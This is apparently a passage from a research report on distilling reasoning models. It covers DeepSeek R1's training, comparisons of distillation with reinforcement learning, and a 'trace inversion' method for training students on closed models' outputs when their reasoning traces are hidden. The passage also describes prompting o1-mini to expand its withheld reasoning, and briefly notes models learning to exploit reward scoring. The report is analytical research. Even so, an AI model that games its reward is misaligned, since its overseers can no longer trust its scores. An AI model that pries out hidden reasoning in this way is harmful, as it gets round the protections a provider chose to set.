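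The claim about content is too strong. The student scored only 3.2 points lower on average when trained on traces with wrong answers, but that is a third of the 9.6 points it gained from correct traces. Most of that loss comes from three AIME questions, so the true loss could be larger or smaller. Randomising every digit did more harm than any change to the structure. Shuffling, deleting or swapping only a third of the steps lowered the student's score by 2.6 to 4 points, about as much as wrong answers did.

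A larger study supports the finding on wrong answers. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had the small model Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. Across several students and five mathematics tests, training on only the incorrect traces gave 94.7% of the improvement that training on the correct ones did. The students also improved on the questions whose wrong solutions they had studied, with Qwen3-4B-Base rising from about 13% correct to 34.6%. A student that was memorising the content should have repeated the errors.

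Yu and colleagues also trained two larger students only on problems that each student already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. One student had 444 such problems and the other had 643, with many traces per problem. Both students improved on the mathematics tests about as much as they did after training on 3,000 random problems. The traces can't have taught them many new answers, so this is probably the clearest evidence for elicitation.

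The mathematics in a trace may still matter, because a trace can reach a wrong answer through one slip and be sound everywhere else. Qwen3-4B is also a weak teacher, and its traces in these experiments averaged only 1,337 tokens. The results show that a student can learn a general habit from poor material, but they don't show what else it might learn from a much better teacher.

Some results fit neither explanation well. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained models from scratch on traces from a formal problem-solving program, so there was no pretrained skill to elicit. Models trained on traces unrelated to their problems performed about as well as models trained on correct ones, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes question-answering experiments in which Llama and Qwen students learned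 more from incorrect traces than from correct ones. These tasks are very different from competition mathematics, where swapping steps between traces severely hurt performance. But the results give reason to doubt that a trace always helps because the student follows its reasoning.

### Small students and strong teachers

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that the best teacher's traces don't help every student, which suggests that traces don't simply carry skill. They trained ten students on solutions to the 7,500 training problems of MATH, using either long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview or short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They averaged each student's scores over five mathematics tests.

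| Student | Long traces | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2% | 54.3% |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions than with long traces, and the advantage of long traces was greatest for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Teacher size had a similar effect. The smallest Qwen student averaged 20.4% after learning from a 3-billion-parameter teacher but 16.9% after learning from a 72-billion-parameter one.

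Elicitation would explain why small models have trouble learning from long traces, since they have less knowledge for a trace to draw out. In support of this, Li, Yue and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than the general model of the same size. But small students may also find long texts harder to imitate, and the tests cut off every answer at about 16,000 tokens, which lowers the scores of students that ramble.

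Mixing long traces with short solutions helps. Qwen2.5-3B reached 45.9% when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, more than with either kind alone. *MI-Distillation* (2026) extends this idea by generating training text from blends of an ordinary model and a reasoning model, so that the text stays closer to what the student would write itself. Training on more examples also helps, as it did for the OpenThoughts models.

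### The trouble with Qwen

Most of these students are Qwen models, and one objection critics raise is that Qwen2.5 has seen the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without being shown the whole question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems exactly, but none from AIME 2025 or another test, both of which appeared after its release.

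Wu and colleagues were studying reinforcement learning and did not test the 32-billion-parameter model that s1 and LIMO used as the student, but it was probably trained on much of the same text. Its scores on MATH500 and AIME 2024 are therefore suspect, both before and after fine-tuning. Memorisation can't explain all of these results, though, because Qwen2.5 could not have memorised the AIME 2025 questions. On those, s1.1 did almost as well as on AIME 2024, and OpenThinker3-7B gained about 45 points.

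The other objection is that Qwen's pretraining included so much mathematics that its students had little left to learn from the traces. Training other models on the same traces tests this elicitation explanation. Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) did so in *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*, using traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. Qwen2.5-14B improved from 80% to 85.3% on MATH500, while Llama-3.1-70B, a model five times the size, fell from 68.0% to 65.3%. The Llama student averaged 12,697 tokens per answer on that test, over three times as many as the Qwen student. When trained on traces with repeated approaches removed, the Llama student averaged only 2,889 tokens and scored 69.7%.

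Llama models can nevertheless become strong reasoners. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student, trained on 800,000 examples, matched its Qwen students on MATH500. The comparison with the model that Luo and colleagues used is loose, because the two had different teachers and different amounts of data. Still, a student that gains almost nothing from a few thousand traces and a great deal from hundreds of thousands has probably learned something new. Elicitation seems to explain the small-data results best, and transfer may account for more of the gain as the training set grows.

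### Outside mathematics

LIMO's student trained only on mathematics, yet its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48.0% to 66.7%. It also improved on recent Chinese examinations, although its training set contained no Chinese problems. Its score on one of them, the 2024 national high-school mathematics league, rose from 27.3% to 75.4%. This pattern is expected if training elicits abilities the student already has, since a habit of working carefully should help in any subject or language it already knows.

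Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of tasks in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and got less encouraging results. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics traces from Qwen3-32B.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 9.3% | 37.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6% | 55.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% |
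| LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 21.9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% |
| HaluEval (detecting invented facts) | 35.7% | 2.3% |

The student improved at science and planning and got worse at coding, medicine and ordinary assistance. Reinforcement learning on the same questions avoided these losses. The student's score of 2.3% on HaluEval, a test of yes-or-no judgements, is far worse than guessing and probably means that it no longer answered in the expected form. Its higher score on ACPBench may partly reflect the opposite change, with more answers in the expected form. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 published reasoning models and found that those trained by supervised fine-tuning often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

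Other students lost much less. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Li, Cao and colleagues trained on 17,000 traces from R1, lost only 0.9 points on instruction following, but 8.6 on grade-school mathematics in several languages. That student was larger and had learned to follow instructions before training on the traces.

There is conflicting evidence about coding. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, training on mathematics traces raised every student's LiveCodeBench score, including that of Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 17.7% to 21.5%. But two of their base models started well below chance on GPQA Diamond, so some of the improvement across these tests may come from learning to give answers in a form the grader can read.

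*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports broader transfer with on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own attempts and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to their tokens. The student gained mathematical skill from the teacher even when all the prompts were about code, science or following instructions. This method is of little use against a closed model because the provider returns text without those probabilities.

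Evidence is limited for agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps with tools. ACPBench consists of questions about plans, and a model can answer them well without being able to carry out a long task.

### What a rival gains from the traces

A distilled student's score overstates how much it gained from the teacher. Much of the ability of the Sky-T1, s1 and LIMO models came from Alibaba's pretrained models, which anyone could download for free. The traces mainly added the habit of working at length, checking the work and changing approach. A rival can teach a model this habit without a closed developer's hidden traces, by using traces from open-weight teachers, from a 4-billion-parameter model, or even traces that end in wrong answers.

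The rival also needs very few traces. LIMO used 817 examples, and Yu and colleagues cite work that found gains from 20 to 50 high-quality traces. An ordinary customer could collect that many without attracting attention, so a provider that shows its traces can't rely on detecting large-scale copying to protect this part of the skill.

How well hiding the traces works therefore depends on the rival's base model. Gudibande and colleagues argued in 2023 that the companies best placed to keep an advantage were those with a lead in data, computing power or algorithms, and that a rival with an equally good base model could easily copy the rest. The later experiments support this for competition mathematics. Hiding the traces probably protects more when the teacher can do things that the rival's base model can't do in any number of attempts. The rival would then have to learn something new from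 the traces, and the results for Llama and for chemistry suggest that this takes hundreds of thousands of examples.

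## Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

A rival that trains a student model on another developer's traces gets a working model but may be no closer to knowing how to build the next one. DeepSeek's R1 is the best case for comparing distillation with reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, then distilled it, and published an account of both. *DeepSeek-R1* appeared in January 2025, and *Nature* published a version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

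### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first built R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no example traces to copy. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek prompted the model only to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. A program rewarded correct answers and use of the tags, with equal weight. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network to score the reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit the network's errors, a problem known as reward hacking.

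The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the model's attempts at a question with one another. The model writes G responses to a question q, and response oᵢ earns reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model tries to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 four times, and answers 21, 7, 3 and 42. The rewards for accuracy are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four had been correct, each of those would have got only +0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the question has no effect on the update.

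Training then adjusts the parameters θ to increase

J(θ) = (1/G) Σᵢ [ min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

Here ρᵢ is the probability of response oᵢ under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Raising ρᵢ increases the objective when the advantage is positive, and lowering it does so when the advantage is negative. The clip limits the gain from a single update. If ε were 0.2, making the correct answer above more than 20% more probable would bring no further gain. The last term penalises the model for diverging from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty.

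Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 responses to each. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and words such as "wait", "however" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages.

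1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of R1-Zero's correct traces, which human annotators and a language model had rewritten in a conversational style.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** It applied GRPO with the same kind of rules, and added a reward for keeping to one language.
3. **Fine-tuning.** It used the stage 2 model to generate the reasoning traces for the set of 800,000 examples that it also used for distillation, and fine-tuned the original base model on that set.
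4. **More reinforcement learning.** It trained the result for another 1,700 steps, partly on helpfulness and safety.

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 71.2% | 64.6% |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, based on 147,000 processor-hours at $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounts for about two thirds of that. The total excludes the base model and preliminary experiments on smaller models.

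Stage 3 is a distillation experiment. It produced a model that had no reinforcement learning but scored slightly higher than the stage 2 model whose traces it was trained on. DeepSeek kept only correct traces, which may explain the small lead. The student also had the same base model as its teacher, so the traces probably suited it unusually well. Still, a developer with a base model as good as V3-Base could apparently have reached nearly all of R1's measured reasoning ability by fine-tuning on the right text.

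### One base model trained both ways

DeepSeek also compared the two methods on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems, and fine-tuned another on the 800,000 examples from stage 3.

| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
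| Distillation | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

In DeepSeek's tests, the distilled model scored higher than the one trained with reinforcement learning on every benchmark, by nearly eight questions on AIME and 17 points on LiveCodeBench. Others have measured the distilled model's AIME score at 58.3%, but DeepSeek's figures are the fairer comparison because it tested both models itself.

Distillation also required less work from the student. In the reinforcement learning run, the model wrote more than 5 million attempts, at 512 per step. The distilled model trained on 800,000 finished examples two or three times, a total of 9 to 13 billion tokens. DeepSeek doesn't give the cost of either run, and a full account would have to add the cost of training the teacher, which a rival that copies traces doesn't pay.

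The difference in base models probably explains most of the result. Reinforcement learning could strengthen only solutions that the 32-billion-parameter model happened to find, whereas the traces contained solutions found by a model 20 times its size. DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they failed to improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

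Reinforcement learning can still improve small models. DeepSeek also applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before any reasoning model whose traces could have been in its pretraining data. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version.

DeepSeek draws two conclusions from the comparison. The first is that distilling a stronger model into a smaller one works very well, while training a small model with the paper's reinforcement learning takes enormous computing power and may still give worse results. The second is that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The first conclusion applies to one training recipe, and a better recipe might narrow the gap. The second follows because someone must train a teacher model before anyone can distill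 it.

R1 is strong evidence that traces give a rival the capability without the method. How much of the capability the rival gains depends on its base model. After training on the same 800,000 examples, V3-Base scored 71.2% on GPQA Diamond and Qwen2.5-32B scored 62.1%.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning does little more than make a base model more reliable at what it can already do. If so, a rival with a weak base model can't close the gap by running its own reinforcement learning.

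Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B, so its pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the base model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its pass@128 is about 96%, while the trained model's can't exceed 50%.

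Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher at pass@1 on every mathematics benchmark, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved almost no problems that its base model couldn't. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

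By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored well above its base model at every value of k, so Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in reasoning patterns that the base model lacks. They based this on only one distilled model, which was trained on 800,000 examples. In the study by Li, Cao and colleagues, training on 17,000 traces had an effect much more like that of reinforcement learning, because the students mostly learned to solve in one attempt problems that had previously taken them several. Distillation probably needs a large set of traces to widen the range of problems a student can solve.

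A model with hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by luck or bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one sound trace for five of the six problems they could judge. This is reassuring, but the sample is very small. Luck is less of a concern with coding problems, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident, and the pattern there was the same.

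*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes the strongest case against the idea that reinforcement learning merely reshuffles reasoning the base model already had. It argues that rewarding correct answers also favours correct reasoning, even though no checker evaluates the trace. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so it gets a higher advantage on average. On this view, pass@k is the wrong measure because it gives full credit for a lucky answer and ignores the quality of the reasoning.

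*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects that the measure ignores reliability and proposes counting the problems that a model solves on at least a given share of attempts. In the two-problem example, with the threshold at half of all attempts, the base model meets it on neither problem and the trained model meets it on one. The paper also notes that later studies found the range of solvable problems growing in some domains and shrinking in others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can exceed the base model's limits if it presents problems in a suitable order.

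The narrowing seems real, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a mechanism. The losses fall mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves. At a 2% success rate, as on problem B, only 28% of groups of 16 attempts contain a correct one. The other groups provide no signal on that problem, while training on other problems keeps changing the model. In a test on 3,000 prompts, holding the model close to its base version on such problems preserved the rare solutions. This suggests that the narrowing is more a fixable flaw in current recipes than a limit of reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues left open whether training on a larger scale would change their result.

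Copied traces are most useful on the problems that a base model solves only rarely, since they supply the missing solutions.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

DeepSeek gave its distilled models no reinforcement learning, although it expected that this "could substantially boost model performance", and left that work to others. DeepCoder-14B is an open coding model made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. Yue and colleagues tested it on LiveCodeBench and found the familiar pattern, in which it beat the distilled student when each model had few attempts per problem but fell behind when they had many. So further training can make a distilled student more dependable, but in this case it didn't extend the range of problems the student could solve.

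Comparing R1 with R1-Zero gives a better idea of how much starting from traces helps. R1-Zero started without traces and trained for about 198 hours on 512 processors. R1 started with thousands of cleaned-up traces and took about 80 hours on the same number of processors, including its second round of reinforcement learning. After its first round of reinforcement learning, R1 scored 4 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME and 5 points lower on GPQA Diamond, but 13.5 points higher on LiveCodeBench. Training on the traces alone, before reinforcement learning, had brought the base model to 59.0% on AIME.

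The comparison isn't controlled, because the two runs differed in their rewards and length limits, and R1 gained part of its final score from the 800,000 examples. DeepSeek also had to train R1-Zero to get the traces, and that took 101,000 of the 147,000 processor-hours. A rival that could collect similar traces from somebody else's model would skip that step.

Copied traces therefore probably let a rival start its own reinforcement learning at a lower cost. It is much less certain whether they also improve the final model, because none of these experiments ran the same reinforcement learning from the same base model with and without another developer's traces.

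### When the teacher scores the student's attempts

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher rates each token of the student's own attempts, combines features of both routes. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) gives the loss for one question c as

L(θ) = E[ Σₜ log ( π_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) / π_T(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) ) ]

where π_θ is the student's probability for token xₜ, π_T is the teacher's, and E is the average over attempts that the student writes. If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the token adds 2.30 to the loss. If the teacher gives it 0.8, it reduces the loss by 0.47. Training makes tokens that the teacher finds implausible less likely. Mathematically this is reinforcement learning with a reward at every token.

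Ordinary distillation trains the student only on text that the teacher wrote, so when the student makes a mistake, it is in a situation that its training may not have covered. On-policy distillation trains the student on text it wrote itself, which includes those situations.

Distillation also takes less computation than reinforcement learning. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3 report found that distilling its small models took about a tenth of the processor-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a replication that matched reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the computation. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports a score of 70% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 processor-hours, compared with 17,920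 for reinforcement learning. The ratio is the same as Qwen's, so the article may have combined Qwen's hours with Thinking Machines' score. Either way, the comparison omits the computation required for the teacher.

The teacher's scores have weaknesses too. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that they measure how probable each token is under the teacher model, given its context, and don't check the final answer. A student can therefore score well and still give a wrong answer. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* finds that the teacher's guidance also becomes less reliable further into the student's text.

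A rival can't get these scores from a closed model, so the low cost mostly benefits developers distilling their own models and anyone using an open-weight teacher. NVIDIA, for example, used more than ten specialised teachers for its Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Hugging Face.

### What outsiders can infer from a trace

An experienced reader could infer some of how R1-Zero was trained from its traces. They are long and contain backtracking and checks of results, all of which became more common during reinforcement learning. The mixture of English and Chinese suggests that the base model was trained on both languages and that switching between them wasn't penalized. The final answer is usually in a box, which suggests that a program extracts it from there.

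The clues that reasoning traces give about training are easy to misread. s1's student also writes "Wait" and checks its work, but it learned this from 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning. R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero writes "we" or avoids pronouns, but this is because DeepSeek rewrote the cold-start examples, mainly to please users. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the vivid style of the traces primarily reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". R1's consistent use of one language has at least two causes, the filtering of its examples and an extra reward for consistency, and a reader of the traces couldn't separate their effects.

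A rival can't recognise most of a training method from the model's finished solutions, including how the developer chose problems and checked answers. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check them. For thousands of programming-contest problems whose tests were not public, it had a language model write candidate tests, then kept those that known correct programs passed and known faulty ones failed.

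The settings are equally hard to recover. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the clip value ε to 10, and it reports that lower values could hurt performance and higher ones could make training unstable. It doubled R1-Zero's maximum response length to about 65,000 tokens after step 8,200, and accuracy and response length jumped. The word "wait" also became much more common after step 8,000. The longer limit may have contributed to this, but a reader who noticed the change might attribute it to the reward alone.

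The reasoning traces don't show the training software either. DeepSeek split the work into separate modules for writing responses, running reward models, checking answers and updating parameters. It ran the slow answer checks while other modules were working, so that expensive processors didn't sit idle.

Failed experiments may be the hardest part of a training method to reconstruct, since they leave nothing in the finished model, and a rival that doesn't know about them might spend months repeating them. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and models learned to exploit the scoring. It also tried a search method based on that of the game-playing program AlphaGo, but there were too many possible continuations at each point. When it trained with a model that rated helpfulness, the ratings rose while performance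 on programming contests fell, so it used such ratings only in the last 400 steps of stage 4.

Some training secrets are more valuable than others. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO, and found only minor differences in performance. Guo and colleagues say that bringing out a base model's potential depends mainly on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. A rival that correctly guessed the algorithm from the traces would still lack the questions and the checker.

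Traces therefore reveal very little of the method. Public knowledge of R1's training comes from DeepSeek's own account, which is incomplete. In DeepSeek's paper, Guo and colleagues equate R1-Zero's 10,400 steps with 1.6 passes through the training questions, which implies a pool of about 208,000 of them, but they list fewer than 90,000 reasoning problems for R1. They released only samples of the data.

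Unlike traces, the account nevertheless gave other developers a method they could try to improve. Gibney (2025) reports in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that by September 2025 researchers were applying R1's methods to other models and trying to extend them beyond mathematics and coding. A developer with only R1's traces inherits R1's weaknesses. In software engineering, R1 improved little on DeepSeek's ordinary model because the tests took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning there. A model trained on R1's traces would have had little to copy in that field, whereas a developer that knew the method could build faster tests and train a model on them.

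## Experiments with hidden, summarised or altered traces

In the experiments so far, users could read the traces of every reasoning model that served as a teacher. We therefore can't tell from those results how much a rival loses when the provider hides the traces. To measure that, researchers have to train students on what the provider still shows, usually an answer and perhaps a summary, and compare them with students trained on the real traces.

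### A copy of o1 without its traces

The first well-known attempt came ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) had first tried to reproduce the model with tree search, in which a program explores many solution paths and a language model writes the corrections that connect them. In the second part of the project, they switched to distillation through OpenAI's API.

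The API didn't return o1's traces, which the team says made "careful prompting" necessary. In a footnote, the team cites OpenAI's terms of use and says it will not fully disclose the procedure. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of such projects, reports that the team prompted o1-mini, a smaller model in the o1 family, to expand the summary of its reasoning. The training text was therefore o1-mini's later account of its reasoning, and nobody outside OpenAI could check how closely that account followed the hidden trace.

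The student was Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which already specialised in mathematics. Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on olympiad-level solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten at greater length, then on tens of thousands of examples from o1.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 21 of 30 | 90.0% |
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% |
| Student | 13 of 30 | 87.2% |

According to the paper's subtitle, the student surpassed o1-preview, which wasn't its teacher. The margin was one AIME question and fewer than ten MATH500 problems. The student answered eight fewer AIME questions correctly than o1-mini.

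A bigger problem is that the paper gives no score for the student before fine-tuning or after its first stage. Without those scores, readers can't separate the contribution of o1-mini's text from what Qwen's pretraining and GPT-4o-mini's rewriting had already provided. The later s1 student, with less than half as many parameters, solved 15 AIME questions after training on 1,000 traces, so a good mathematical base model may not have needed much from o1-mini.

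The team also fine-tuned a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size on about 5,000 of the o1 examples and their Chinese translations, and this time reported scores from before and after. Three experts rated its answers to everyday questions higher after fine-tuning, and their ratings for one set of 50 questions rose from 77.2 to 87.2 out of 100. But its accuracy on a Chinese test of general knowledge fell from 69.1% to 62.7%. Huang and colleagues found that the student had begun to write as if it were using a search engine, and made up the search results.

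They were uneasy about their own success because, they argued, a team that distils o1 learns nothing about how OpenAI made it and has to wait for OpenAI's next model before it can improve. To discourage the practice, they graded o1 replication projects on transparency. Their own project came first with 79 points out of 100, even though it withheld the prompts its result depended on.

### Writing a trace to fit the answer

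Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) ran a much better controlled test in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, without asking the closed model to reveal any reasoning. Their technique, trace inversion, uses a separately trained model to write a plausible trace from a question, its answer and the provider's summary of the reasoning, if one is shown. It works in four steps.

1. The rival collects questions, traces and answers from an open-weight reasoning model, here called the helper. Another model condenses each trace into a summary that resembles the closed provider's summaries. The rival now has thousands of examples for which it knows both the summary and the trace behind it.
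2. It trains an inversion model to work backwards from the summary to the trace.
3. It sends new questions to the closed model and stores the answers and summaries. The inversion model writes a trace for each.
4. It fine-tunes the student on the questions, the invented traces and the closed model's answers.

In the second step the training minimises

L(I) = E[ − log p_I(t′ | x′, y′, b′) ]

where x′ is a question, t′, y′ and b′ are the helper's trace, answer and summary, p_I is the probability that the inversion model gives to the trace, and E is the average over all examples. This is the same next-token loss as in ordinary fine-tuning, except that the model reads the answer and the summary before it has to produce the trace. If the provider shows no summary, the rival leaves out b′ and trains a separate inversion model.

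One of the paper's examples shows where the content of an inverted trace comes from. The problem is to find the k for which ka + b is parallel to a − 3b, where a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). The summary from GPT-5.4 mini, a closed OpenAI model, is nearly useless because most of it is about intending to be clear. But the answer contains the whole calculation: the two vectors are (k − 3, 2k + 2) and (10, −4), their components must be in proportion, and so k = −1/3. The inversion model expands this into a long monologue that starts with what "same direction" means, derives the equation, and then returns to whether a negative multiple is allowed. The mathematics was already in the answer, and the inversion model added the hesitation and the checking. A provider that hides its traces but returns worked solutions therefore still reveals a good deal of the reasoning.

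Zhang and colleagues measured how closely inverted traces resemble real ones by treating DeepSeek's R1 as if it were closed. Their helper was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a far weaker model. The inverted traces averaged 4,972 tokens, 81% of the length of R1's. They scored 53 out of 100 for word overlap with R1's traces, compared with 35 for traces from a Qwen model that had received instructions but no inversion training. Overlap is a crude measure, because any two attempts at the same problem share its numbers and much of its vocabulary. It also matters little to a rival, who only needs text that trains a student well.

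A rival can't use an inverted trace to learn how the closed model was made, though. The inversion model learned its style from the helper, so any habits in the trace are evidence about the helper's training.

### How much of R1's benefit inverted traces recover

The main experiments compare students trained on five kinds of text:

- the target model's answers alone
- its summaries and answers
- the helper's own traces and answers, which a rival can get without querying the target at all
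- inverted traces with the target's answers
- the target's real traces and answers, which the rival wouldn't have

Each training set covered about 10,000 questions from the OpenThoughts collection. The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team could include the real traces when R1 was the target, so this version of the experiment directly measures what protection hiding them would have given. The inverted traces in the table come from the weak helper.

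| Training text | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| R1's answers with summaries | 63.0% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| Weak helper's traces | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |
| Inverted traces, with summaries | 71.8% | 50.2% | 36.3% | 24.2% |
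| Inverted traces, no summaries | 66.4% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 16.3% |
| R1's real traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

Qwen gained 15.4 points on JEEBench from the real traces and 8.0 from the inverted ones. Llama gained 17.5 points on MATH500 from the real traces and 8.1 from the inverted ones, and about 7 points on JEEBench from either kind. Qwen gained only one point on MATH500 even from R1's real traces, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its developers had already optimised it for that benchmark.

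Where real traces helped, inverted traces gave between about half and all of the benefit. The paper describes Qwen's 36.3% on JEEBench as matching the 43.7% from real traces, which is too generous. By these figures, hiding R1's traces would have given some protection, but far from complete protection.

The summaries made a large difference when the helper was weak. Without them, Qwen's gain on JEEBench shrank to 1.4 points, Llama had no gain there, and Qwen's MATH500 score fell below where it had started. The inversion model had less information to work from, and training it with a 1.5-billion-parameter helper wasn't enough to compensate. Withholding summaries might therefore protect a provider against this attack more than making the traces harder to extract. The experiment probably overstates the attack's effectiveness here, because R1's API returns full traces and the summaries presumably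 came from the same Qwen model that summarised the helper's traces. A commercial provider's summaries would be less similar to those the inversion model was trained on.

When R1 served as its own helper, students trained on the inverted traces sometimes did better than those trained on the real ones. Llama, for example, scored 62.0% on MATH500 when trained on traces inverted without summaries, and 59.6% when trained on real traces. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to cleaner text, since an inversion model that is given the answer can leave out the dead ends. Llama's gain is only 12 problems out of 500, so it could also be chance.

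### A closed target, GPT-5.4 mini

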